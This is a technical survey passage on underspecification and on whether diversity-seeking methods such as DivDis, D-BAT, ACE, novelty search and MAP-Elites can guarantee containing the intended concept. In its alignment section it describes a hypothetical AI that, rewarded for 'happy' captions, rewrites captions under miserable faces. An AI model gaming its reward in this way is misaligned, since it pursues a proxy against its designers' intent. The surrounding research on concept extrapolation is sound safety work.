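# Can diversity-seeking search guarantee that the intended generalization is among the hypotheses it finds?

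## What it means for a set of hypotheses to contain the intended one

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, but more than one rule often fits the examples. Suppose that in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels stand on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background will both label every training photograph correctly. They differ on a cow in the desert, which the training photographs don't include. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this example to motivate a method that trains several classifiers at once, pushes them to disagree on unlabelled photographs, and chooses among them later.

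Ordinary training returns one candidate rule, or hypothesis. Disagreement-based ensembles return a varied set of hypotheses, as do novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms, which come from evolutionary computation. Such a set is useful if it includes the intended concept, which is the rule the designers want. Whether it does depends on several things that are easy to confuse. Source data are the labelled training examples, and target data are unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which people will use the system.

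### Why the examples leave the rule open

The problem is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out examples from the training domain. The held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples (the held-out cows are on grass too), so they cannot expose the differences between these predictors. The paper found that such predictors behaved very differently in deployment, in areas as far apart as computer vision and medical genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) quantifies underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside the training distribution.

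The difference appears under distribution shift, when the mix of inputs in use (the target data) differs from the mix in training (the source data). A feature that predicts the label on source data but fails on target data is a shortcut. Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that networks misclassify cows on beaches. Lee and colleagues cite a medical case in which many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting drains and then fail on the patients who still need a diagnosis.

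Many datasets contain a few exceptions, such as a water bird photographed on land, and a training method can give those exceptions extra weight. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of complete correlation, where the shortcut and the intended concept agree on every source example. In that case there are no exceptions to reweight, and the source labels can't show which concept is the intended one. The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree.

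### Why training tends to return the simplest fit

When several hypotheses fit the training data, the one that ordinary training returns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to select some fitting hypotheses over others. For neural networks, this bias is towards simple rules.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to show how strong simplicity bias can be. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to classify perfectly. After training networks on these images, they shuffled one half at a time so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. Ordinary ensembles,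 in which several networks start from different random weights, did not fix this. Every member has the same bias, so training more of them mostly yields more digit classifiers.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a partial explanation of why training can stop at a simple rule. It shows that gradient descent can move through a series of plateaus, and that on each plateau a wide network computes only what a much narrower one could. Each escape from a plateau adds a little complexity, such as one more effective neuron or attention head. If a rule from an early plateau already fits every source example, no error remains to drive training to the next plateau. The results on where the plateaus lie cover a broad class of architectures, but the explanation of why training moves from one to the next relies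 partly on heuristic arguments and two-layer cases.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a cost formula that makes the case of complete correlation easy to see. They model a network as choosing the rule p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's misfit costs. When the shortcut fits a little worse than the intended concept, enough data will pay for the more complex rule. Under complete correlation both rules fit equally well, D is the same for both, and the shorter rule wins at every N. More source data of the same kind does not help.

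The preference for simple functions that produces background classifiers is also a large part of why networks generalise at all. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output. They fixed the labels of 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that fit. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks do better when the target is simple because they lean towards simple functions. A diversity method therefore has to counteract this preference without eliminating it. The preference can be shifted, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to make networks use the photograph half of Shah's images.

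### The admissible set and containment

Let F be the class of hypotheses under consideration and L_S(f) the expected error of hypothesis f on the source distribution. Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as

F^ε = { f in F : L_S(f) ≤ ε }.

The admissible set contains every hypothesis in the class that fits the source data to within a small error ε. Statisticians use the name Rashomon set for a similar set, which measures the tolerance from the best model's loss instead of from zero. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that computing the Rashomon set exactly for a neural network is generally intractable. Researchers can train the network many times and keep the runs that fall within the tolerance, but this gives only the part of the set that the training procedure happens to reach.

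The set of hypotheses is usually infinite, but most of the differences between hypotheses are irrelevant. Lee and colleagues therefore take a finite set D of unlabelled target inputs and treat two hypotheses as the same if they give the same label to every input in D. With C classes and n inputs, this leaves at most C^n distinct labellings. For two classes and a hundred photographs, that is about 10^30.

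Now let G = {h_1, ..., h_K} be the set that some method generates, and c the intended concept. G contains c exactly, on D, if some member of G gives the same label as c to every input in D. Exact agreement is a lot to ask of a trained network, so the useful notion is looser. G contains c within δ if some member disagrees with c on at most a share δ of the target distribution:

min over i of Pr[ h_i(x) ≠ c(x) ] ≤ δ, with x drawn from the target distribution.

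The probability here is the target error that Daniels and colleagues use. Their training goal is more demanding because they want a separate classifier for each correlated concept and add up the classifiers' errors.

A claim that a set contains the intended concept is informative only when δ is well below the mix rate. With two concepts, the shortcut's target error is exactly the mix rate. If the rules disagree on one target input in ten, the background classifier is within 0.1 of the intended concept, so a set of only background classifiers "contains" the intended concept at δ = 0.1.

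### Two features, four rules

The smallest example has two binary features, A and B, so each input can be written as two digits, with A first. The training data contain only 00, labeled 0, and 11, labeled 1. These examples don't determine the labels of 01 and 10, so four rules fit the data.

| Rule | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
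| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the photographs, let A be "the animal is a cow", let B be "the background is grass", and let label 1 mean cow. The table then includes two classifiers that the opening example left out. AND calls a picture a cow only if it shows both a cow and grass, and OR does so if it shows either. Lee and colleagues observe that the label of a single desert cow is enough to pick the right classifier, which is true if the only candidates are A and B. With all four candidates, that label eliminates B and AND but leaves A and OR, and separating those requires the label of a camel on grass.

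With k features there are 2^k possible inputs. Training on all-zeros and all-ones fixes the labels of two of them, and each of the other 2^k − 2 can take either label, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the training data. That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three, and 1,073,741,824 for five.

The example also shows that containment differs from coverage, which is the share of a space that the generated set reaches. A set holding A, B and OR covers three quarters of the admissible set, but it does not contain the intended concept if the designers meant AND.

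### Five conditions for success

For the whole procedure to deliver the intended concept, the hypothesis class must be able to represent that concept, and the concept must fit the source data and differ from its rivals on the inputs that the method measures. The search must also reach the concept within its budget, and someone must recognise it when choosing among the hypotheses found.

Designers choose the class of hypotheses before any search begins, without being sure that it contains the intended one. If the class holds only single-feature rules, five features leave five candidates instead of a billion, and the search is trivial. But if the intended concept is a conjunction of features, searching that class will never find it.

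The intended concept often isn't guaranteed to fit the labels well. It may explain them slightly worse than a rival does, because labels come from measurements, which have quirks. Marty and colleagues describe a case where a model uses incidental cues to work out which environment an example came from, and so predicts source labels better than the robust rule can. Setting ε too tight excludes the robust rule, while a loose ε keeps it along with a great many others.

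Disagreement training compares hypotheses on target data, while quality-diversity search compares solutions by a behaviour descriptor, a short list of measured features. If the intended concept and the shortcut agree on everything measured, the diversity objective does not reward returning both. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, saw this happen with two disagreement methods, whose test accuracy fell to chance as the mix rate of the unlabelled data approached zero.

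Lee and colleagues train two classifiers by default, but the five-feature example has over a billion admissible rules. A method that returns two of them can include the intended one only if something besides the requirement that the rules differ guides its search. Most of the proofs and experiments on these methods concern what that other guidance is.

Selection is the later step that uses extra information to identify the intended hypothesis in the set. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling the target inputs on which the classifiers disagree most, labelling a random sample, or having a person inspect which image regions each classifier depends on. In their experiments, 16 labels were enough to find the better of two classifiers. Selection can't find the intended concept if the set lacks it. Benoit and colleagues make this point explicitly and assume an oracle that always picks the best member.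 Accuracy under such an oracle directly measures containment. If the best member is right on 93% of target inputs, the set contains the intended concept to within an error of 0.07. Without the oracle, a low score could come from a poor set or a poor choice.

### Why alignment researchers want such sets

Much of the interest in these sets comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, uses the term "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts, describes this as safely extending a concept or goal defined in a narrow training situation to a more general one.

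In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a toy case in which an AI system earns reward for images of smiling people captioned "happy" and none for images of unsmiling people captioned "sad". Rewarding the caption and rewarding the smile are equivalent in training, but they differ once the system gains the ability to change the captions. A system that follows the caption will then write "happy" under miserable faces. Armstrong wants the system to notice the difference and produce both candidate goals, so that people can say which they meant. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, tests the idea on a classifier that was supposed to find tanks but had learned to tell bright images from dark ones. Their algorithm proposed a second hypothesis, and a person could tell it from the first using a couple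 of images that the two classified differently.

The plan depends on the set containing the intended hypothesis, and Armstrong acknowledges that it may not. Armstrong believes that "make actual people happy" ranks fairly close behind "make videos of happy people" among the explanations of such data, but has not proved it, and says that no theory shows extrapolation must succeed or must fail. The interview also illustrates how much depends on the target data, using images made of two stacked copies of the same digit. People see two features in these images, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. Only unlabelled images in which particular features no longer appear together show which distinctions are worth keeping.

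### How this differs from conformal coverage

The "coverage guarantee" in conformal prediction applies to a set of labels for one input, so it doesn't tell us whether a set of hypotheses contains the intended one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common "split" version, which fits a model on half the labelled data, scores how badly the model does on each example in the other half, and uses a high quantile of those scores as a threshold. For a new input, it returns every label whose score falls below the threshold. However poor the model, this set includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α, for an α the user chooses.

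The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new example and the calibration examples must be equally likely to have come in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives a counterexample in which every calibration score is 0 and the new score is 1, so coverage falls to zero. A confident classifier that relies on the background produces this pattern. It makes no errors on cows in fields, so the threshold is 0, and for a cow in a desert the method returns only "camel". In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Chorok Lee (2026) followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the onset of COVID-19 with a 90% coverage target and found that coverage dropped by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Weighted variants of the method can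 correct for some shifts, but they cannot give more weight to desert cows when the calibration data contain none.

A set of hypotheses can include one that gives the right label for each possible input and still not contain the intended concept. Take the set {A, B} from the two-feature example and suppose that the designers meant AND. Rule A gives the right label on 01, and rule B does on 10. For every possible input, at least one of the two rules is right, but neither rule is AND.

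## How disagreement training and quality-diversity search build their sets

In the two-feature example, a method might return either the pair A and B or the pair AND and OR, depending on how it measures the difference between two rules and how it keeps the rules accurate. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train neural networks to agree on the source data and differ on unlabelled inputs. Novelty search and MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, make randomly altered copies of existing solutions and keep some of the copies.

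### DivDis

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, after its two stages, diversify and disambiguate. It trains one neural network that ends in several small output layers, or heads. All the heads use the same internal features, but each makes its own prediction, so each head is a hypothesis. Training minimises

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i),

where f_i is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user sets.

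L_xent is the cross-entropy on source data. It averages −log p over the source examples, where p is the probability that the head gives to the correct label. This term keeps every head accurate on the source data.

L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on target data:

L_MI(f_i, f_j) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) ).

Here ŷ_i is the label that head i predicts for a random target input, and p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) is the frequency of each pair of labels from the two heads. The product p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) is the frequency each pair would have if the heads were statistically independent. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second, so the term is zero when one head's label gives no information about the other's.

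Lee and colleagues point out that a simpler loss, which only rewarded disagreement, would favour pairing a classifier with a copy that reverses all its answers on target data. The two disagree everywhere on that data but depend on the same feature. DivDis instead penalises mutual information, which is as high between a classifier and its reversed copy as between two identical classifiers.

In the two-feature example, suppose the target data contain 00, 01, 10 and 11 in equal numbers. The mutual information is 1 bit between A and itself, 0.31 bits between A and AND, 0.12 bits between AND and OR, and zero between A and B. With two heads, this term therefore favours the pair {A, B}, which contains the intended hypothesis if the designers meant one of the two features but not if they meant AND.

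The last term, L_reg, deals with degenerate labellings. A head that gives the same label to every target input has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant carries no information. DivDis discourages this with

L_reg(f_i) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) ),

where p(y) is the user's guess at how common each label is in the target data. By default the user can copy the shares from the source labels. In the example, a guess of half and half costs A and B nothing but costs AND 0.19 bits, since AND gives label 1 to only a quarter of the inputs. A wrong guess can therefore count against the intended concept, although Lee and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on p(y), and they treat the term as optional.

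Neither target term penalizes a head for being undecided. The published code computes mutual information from the heads' probabilities, not their final labels, so a head that gives each label 50% on every target input has zero mutual information with all the others. It also matches a p(y) that is split evenly between the two labels.

On a toy problem with points in a plane, Lee and colleagues tracked two heads through training. Both heads first learned roughly the function that ordinary training finds. They diverged only after the source loss had fallen and the mutual information began to fall too. Each training step processes one source batch and one target batch, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. On images made of four smaller pictures, any of which predicted the label, two heads did worse than four at recovering the features.

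To select a head, the method scores each target input by the heads' total disagreement, Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|. A person labels the m highest-scoring inputs, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. Heads A and B disagree on inputs 01 and 10. If the designers meant AND, both inputs have label 0, so each head gets one right and one wrong. The tie hints that neither head is the intended concept, but the procedure still returns one of them.

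### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, arrive at a similar method from a worst-case argument. Let h₁ be a model from ordinary training and c the intended concept. Nobody knows c's labels on the target data, so nobody can measure h₁'s target error directly. If c fits the source data, however, then c is in the admissible set, and h₁ can't be further from c than it is from the most distant member of that set:

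L_T(h₁, c) ≤ max over admissible h₂ of L_T(h₁, h₂),

where L_T is the expected disagreement on target data. Finding that distant member gives an estimate of how wrong h₁ could be. It also supplies a second hypothesis in a part of the admissible set that h₁ leaves uncovered.

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, looks for this member by training models one after another. The first model gets ordinary training. The second minimises

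L_S(h₂) + α × (average of A_x(h₁, h₂) over unlabelled inputs x),

where L_S is the source loss, α is a weight, and A_x measures agreement on input x:

A_x(h₁, h₂) = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ assigns to label 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would produce different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ assigns 90% to label 1. If h₂ does the same, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (with natural logarithms). If h₂ assigns 90% to label 0 instead, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty drops to 0.20.

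With more than two classes, the algorithm takes the class that the new model ranks highest and groups all the others together, which reduces the problem to two labels. For larger ensembles, it averages each new model's penalty over all the earlier models. With only two labels, if h₁ confidently predicts 0 for an input and h₂ confidently predicts 1, a third model can't differ from both. Its average penalty on that input is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 50%. So after D-BAT has found A and B, the agreement term doesn't push a third model towards AND or OR on the inputs 01 and 10. The source data and the network's inductive bias have to determine what the third model predicts there.

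Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but they found it unstable and advise against it. On a toy problem, joint training produced two models that were still relatively simple but more complex than those from training in sequence. It missed the simplest model, which ordinary training finds and training in sequence always keeps. Because the simplest rule is sometimes the intended one, joint training can leave the intended generalization out of the set.

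Daniels and colleagues note that training the models in sequence has its own weakness. The second model learns to differ from whatever the first one learned. If the network has no strong preference between two concepts, the first model may mix them, for example by using both the animal and the background. The second model then learns to oppose that mixture, so neither model cleanly captures either concept.

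D-BAT doesn't require the unlabelled inputs to come from the target distribution. One experiment on tumour images used scans from hospitals that were in neither the training set nor the test set. But when the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the source images, the second model can match the first on anything that looks like source data and give the opposite answer on everything else. This satisfies the loss without teaching the second model anything new about the task. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this failure. Large networks were more prone to it and needed a smaller α. The best values of α across the experiments ranged from one millionth to 1.

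### The mix rate, and how ACE uses it

The D-BAT penalty applies to every unlabelled input, including those on which the concepts agree. If the target data include a cow on grass, the animal rule and the background rule both label it "cow", but the penalty still pushes the second model towards "camel". How much harm this does depends on the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues define it, for concepts C₁ to C_F, as

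r = Pr[ C_i(x) ≠ C_j(x) for at least one pair i, j ], with x drawn from the target distribution.

Some papers instead report the spurious ratio, the share of target inputs on which the shortcut and the intended concept agree. For two concepts it equals 1 − r, so a spurious ratio of 0.9 is a mix rate of 0.1. With three or more concepts, r is the share of target inputs on which any two of them disagree, so a particular pair may disagree much less often. Lee and colleagues also plot a "mix ratio", but it describes the source data. It is 0 when the source correlation is complete and 1 when the source data have the same mix as the target data.

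The mix rate changes what each loss favours. With the four inputs in equal numbers, A and B disagree on half of the target data, and their mutual information is zero. Removing 00 and 11 from the target data raises the mix rate to 1, which makes A and B exact opposites and raises their mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit. DivDis then penalises the pair it favoured before, while D-BAT's agreement term is at its lowest for that pair. Consistent with this, Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis worked best at a mix rate of about 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

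ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" that Daniels and colleagues propose, takes a user-supplied lower bound r̄ on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the concepts disagree. The loss encourages disagreement on only that share of inputs. As in DivDis, all heads train together and fit the source labels.

The algorithm begins by listing the disagreement groups, which are the patterns of labels in which at least two heads differ. Two heads have two such groups, (0,1) and (1,0), and F heads have 2^F − 2. For each target input x and each group g, it multiplies the probabilities that the heads give to the group's labels:

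p^g(x) = p₁(c₁^g | x) × … × p_F(c_F^g | x),

where c_j^g is the label that group g assigns to head j. The result is the probability that x belongs to the group, according to the current heads. ACE then takes the k_g inputs with the highest probability, where k_g is the number of target inputs times the group's share of the lower bound, rounded down. On those inputs only, it trains the heads as if the group's labels were correct:

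L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) × Σ over the top k_g inputs x of Σ_j −log p_j(c_j^g | x),

where λ_g weights the group.

Suppose there are 1,000 target photographs and r̄ is 0.1, so each of the two groups gets 50 photographs. For a photograph of a cow in the desert, head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.60 and head 2 gives it 0.45. The probability of the pattern "cow, camel" is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, and that of "camel, cow" is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. If 0.33 is among the 50 highest values for "cow, camel", training makes head 1 more confident in "cow" and head 2 more confident in "camel". Photographs outside both groups add nothing to the target loss, so the heads can still agree on cows in fields.

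In practice, ACE repeats this selection in every batch and gradually raises the bound from zero to r̄. By default, it divides the bound equally among the groups. When the groups are likely to be uneven, a variant instead ranks all combinations of input and group together and takes the most probable. The user can also rule out a group. In a task about detecting faked measurements, Daniels and colleagues used only one of the two groups because they knew that tampering never occurred when the real outcome was good.

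Training towards definite labels prevents the undecided heads that DivDis allows. It also tends to move the boundary between labels into regions with few inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume that such sparse regions separate human concepts. This is a substantive assumption about the world, and the loss does not test it.

ACE amplifies differences that the heads already have. If the early differences follow the animal and the background, ACE turns them into two clean concepts. But it can also amplify differences that follow something irrelevant, and Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as a fundamental limitation.

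The other limitation Daniels and colleagues list is the choice of the bound r̄. They suggest training with a range of bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. If the bound is below the true mix rate, there are enough disputed inputs and the loss should stay about the same. If it is above, the algorithm has to force disagreement where the concepts agree, and the loss should get worse. This signal was very strong on synthetic images and moderately strong on more realistic ones. However, they set the cutoff for "worse" using the true mix rate and test performance, which a user wouldn't have.

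### Novelty search

In most evolutionary algorithms, a fitness score measures how close each solution is to the goal, and the fittest solutions reproduce. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced this score with a measure of how unusual a solution's behaviour is. They addressed deceptive problems, in which progress by the obvious measure leads to a dead end. For example, a robot in a maze may have to move away from the exit before it can reach it, and a fitness score based on distance to the exit eliminates robots that do.

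To compare behaviours, the search uses a behaviour descriptor, such as the robot's final position. The literature also uses "behaviour characterization" and "feature". The novelty score of a solution x is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours in descriptor space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1}^{k} dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour and dist is a distance that the user chooses for the task. Imagine a corridor in which earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres, and let k be 2. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres has neighbours at 2 and 3, so its score is 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres scores 3, and one that stops at 10 metres scores 4.

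The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier solutions. A solution enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold ρ_min. Without the archive, the population could leave a region and later be rewarded for returning to it as if it were new. Versions differ in how they manage the archive. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes one that uses 20 neighbours, adds every solution, and deletes the least novel whenever the archive exceeds 2,500 solutions.

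The novelty score contains no term for quality. Lehman and Stanley check each new solution against the goal only to know when to stop. This works for a maze because it is easy to check whether the robot has reached the exit. When the labels don't determine the intended concept, no such test is available during the search, so a later selection step can find the concept only if the archive contains it.

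Lehman and Stanley argue that the task itself keeps the space of possible behaviours small enough to explore. In a maze, the robot's body and the walls allow only a limited range of outcomes, and a huge number of different controllers bring the robot to the same spot. This argument is weaker for classifiers, because a flexible network can give almost any combination of labels to a set of unlabelled photographs.

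Novelty search also has an inductive bias, which comes from how it builds networks rather than from rewarding novelty. Lehman and Stanley combine the search with NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complex ones. With a limited budget, this ordering favours simple solutions, much as gradient descent does.

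A later variant, novelty search with local competition, brings back quality by giving each solution a second score, the share of its nearest neighbours that have lower fitness. A slow walker with an unusual body can then survive if it is faster than walkers with similar bodies.

### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) made the competition between similar solutions explicit. The user chooses a quality measure f(x) and a descriptor b(x), then divides each dimension of the descriptor into intervals to form a grid of cells, each of which can hold one solution. For robot designs, f could be speed and b could be height and weight. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on.

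It fills the grid as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several match the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and take its solution as the parent.
3. Make a randomly altered copy of the parent.
4. Compute the copy's quality and descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If it is occupied, keep whichever of the two has the higher quality.
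6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The filled cells form the archive, and the search draws new parents from them, so it can reach unusual regions through a series of small changes. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of solutions in one experiment, most had parents from nearby cells, but full lineages often crossed large parts of the grid.

A cell may stay empty because no solution has that combination of features, as when a robot's height and weight are physically incompatible, or because such solutions exist but the search failed to produce one. The finished map looks the same in both cases.

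Each cell also keeps only one solution, although infinitely many may match it. In Mouret and Clune's version, a new solution replaces the current one only if it is better. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies a version in which the new solution also replaces the current one when they tie. If quality means accuracy on source data, the shortcut and the intended concept get the same score when they are completely correlated. If both fall in one cell, Mouret and Clune's version keeps whichever of the two the search found first, while the other version keeps whichever it found last.

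A finer grid or a longer descriptor would separate more solutions, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Quality Diversity*, one descriptor for maze robots records the main direction of travel in each fifth of the trial. Four directions and five periods give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and ten periods would give more than a million. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to divide descriptor space into a fixed number of regions around chosen centres. The regions then grow as dimensions are added, so more solutions compete for the same place.

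A quality-diversity algorithm can store its solutions in a grid or in an unstructured archive, like the one in novelty search. The framework in *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) covers both and treats the type of archive as one interchangeable part of the algorithm.

### Archive coverage and QD-score

Archive coverage is the share of cells that a search fills:

archive coverage = (filled cells) / (cells that some solution could fill).

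The denominator, the number of cells that can be filled, is usually unknown. For a related measure of reliability, Mouret and Clune leave out any cell that no run of any algorithm filled, so that a search isn't penalised for missing something impossible. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it makes the measure less useful for checking whether a set contains the intended solution, because a solution that every algorithm misses doesn't lower any algorithm's score.

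The QD-score adds up the quality of the best solution in each filled cell:

QD-score = Σ_m max { f(x) : x in the archive and b(x) in cell m },

with an empty cell m counting as zero. In the smallest maze in *Quality Diversity*, a robot that reaches the exit has a quality of 1,000, so the maximum over 1,024 cells is 1,024,000. The score can expose poor solutions that coverage overlooks. One MAP-Elites run filled every cell and still scored only about 421,000, because many of its robots just drove around inside a dead end.

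Bossek and Sudholt similarly distinguish coverage, where every cell holds some solution, from optimal coverage, where every cell holds a solution with the highest measured quality possible in that cell. If two solutions in a cell tie for the highest quality, either one satisfies optimal coverage.

### The same structure in both families

Lee and colleagues list quality-diversity algorithms among the related work for DivDis, and the parallel is close. Take n unlabelled target inputs x₁ to x_n. A hypothesis h has the descriptor

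b(h) = ( h(x₁), …, h(x_n) ),

which is simply its list of predictions. Its quality is −L_S(h), so a lower source loss means higher quality. The heads, or the separate models in D-BAT, form the archive.

One recent quality-diversity objective even has nearly the same form as the DivDis loss. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method called SQUAD, which drops the grid and adjusts K solutions together by gradient ascent on

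Σ_k f(x_k) − Σ_{i<j} √( f(x_i) f(x_j) ) × exp( −‖b(x_i) − b(x_j)‖² / γ² ).

The first sum rewards quality, as the cross-entropy term does in DivDis. The second sum penalises each pair of solutions with similar descriptors, and γ sets how close two descriptors must be before the penalty becomes large. DivDis penalises mutual information instead. The two measures aren't equivalent, since SQUAD would treat a classifier and its reverse as far apart.

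| Method | What counts as different | What keeps solutions good | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Statistically independent predictions on target data | Source loss for every head | Unlabelled target data, number of heads, loss weights, expected label shares |
| D-BAT | Opposite predictions to those of earlier models | Source loss for every model | Unlabelled data, number of models, weight α |
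| ACE | Confident disagreement on the top-k disputed inputs | Source loss for every head | Unlabelled target data, number of heads, lower bound on the mix rate |
| Novelty search | Large mean distance to the k nearest neighbours | Nothing in the score | Descriptor, distance, k, archive threshold |
| MAP-Elites | A different cell | Competition within each cell | Quality measure, descriptor, grid |

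Novelty search and MAP-Elites use a descriptor, written by a person, to define which differences matter. Disagreement training instead relies on the unlabelled target set, which Lee and colleagues note can be seen as specifying the most important ways for functions to vary. Collecting photographs of cows in deserts is therefore in effect a choice of descriptor, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

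The two methods also treat poor solutions differently. Disagreement training is meant to keep every hypothesis in the admissible set, so a head with a high source loss is a failure. MAP-Elites deliberately stores poor solutions when their cells have nothing better, partly because they may lead to good ones elsewhere. To get a set of admissible hypotheses from its archive, a user would have to discard every solution whose source loss is above ε. With novelty search, that filter could remove most of the archive.

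A quality-diversity archive may hold thousands of solutions, whereas most experiments with DivDis and D-BAT use two hypotheses. If the descriptor is a hypothesis's full list of predictions, it is far longer than any quality-diversity grid could handle. A hundred photographs have about 10^30 possible binary labellings, each of which is a cell, and two heads fill two of them. Any feasible set covers almost none of that space, so whether it contains the intended generalization depends on which few cells the training reaches.

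The archive for the two-feature example is small enough to fill completely. On the disputed inputs 01 and 10, rule A has the descriptor (0,1), B has (1,0), AND has (0,0) and OR has (1,1). Each of the four cells has one admissible rule, so an archive with full coverage must contain the intended concept.

Now suppose the user shortens the descriptor to a single number, the share of these inputs that a rule labels 1. The share is 0 for AND, 1 for OR, and one half for both A and B, so A and B fall in the same cell and the archive can keep only one of them. All four rules fit the source data perfectly, so the way MAP-Elites breaks ties determines which one it keeps. It can fill all three cells and reach the highest possible QD-score with either A or B missing.

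## Proofs that diversity alone does not guarantee the intended hypothesis

Pagliardini and colleagues motivate D-BAT with a diagram showing the admissible set as a region with the intended concept somewhere inside. One trained model may lie far from that concept, but four models spread as widely as possible seem to cover the whole region, so one of them should be close to the concept.

For a generated set G, the property that the diagram relies on is a small covering radius:

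R(G) = max over admissible h of [ min over i of Pr[ h_i(x) ≠ h(x) ] ], with x drawn from the target distribution.

R(G) is the distance from the admissible hypothesis farthest from G to its nearest member of G. If we know only that the intended concept fits the source data, G is guaranteed to have a member within δ of it only when R(G) is at most δ. Spreading the members of G apart does not ensure this. Two points at opposite ends of a circle's diameter are as far apart as possible, but a point a quarter of the way round is far from both. How much of the admissible set a few spread-out models can cover depends on the set's size and shape.

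### Counting the labellings

With q classes, n target inputs have q^n possible labellings, or 2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30 for two classes and 100 inputs. Benoit and colleagues observe that when the source examples determine none of the target labels, all of these labellings remain admissible for a sufficiently expressive hypothesis class, such as large neural networks.

Allowing some error helps less than one might expect. The number of labellings within ten errors of any one hypothesis is

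C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,10) ≈ 1.94 × 10^13,

where C(100,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of 100. Dividing 2^100 by this number shows that a covering radius of 0.1 takes at least 6.5 × 10^16 hypotheses. Even a radius of 0.3 takes more than 25,000.

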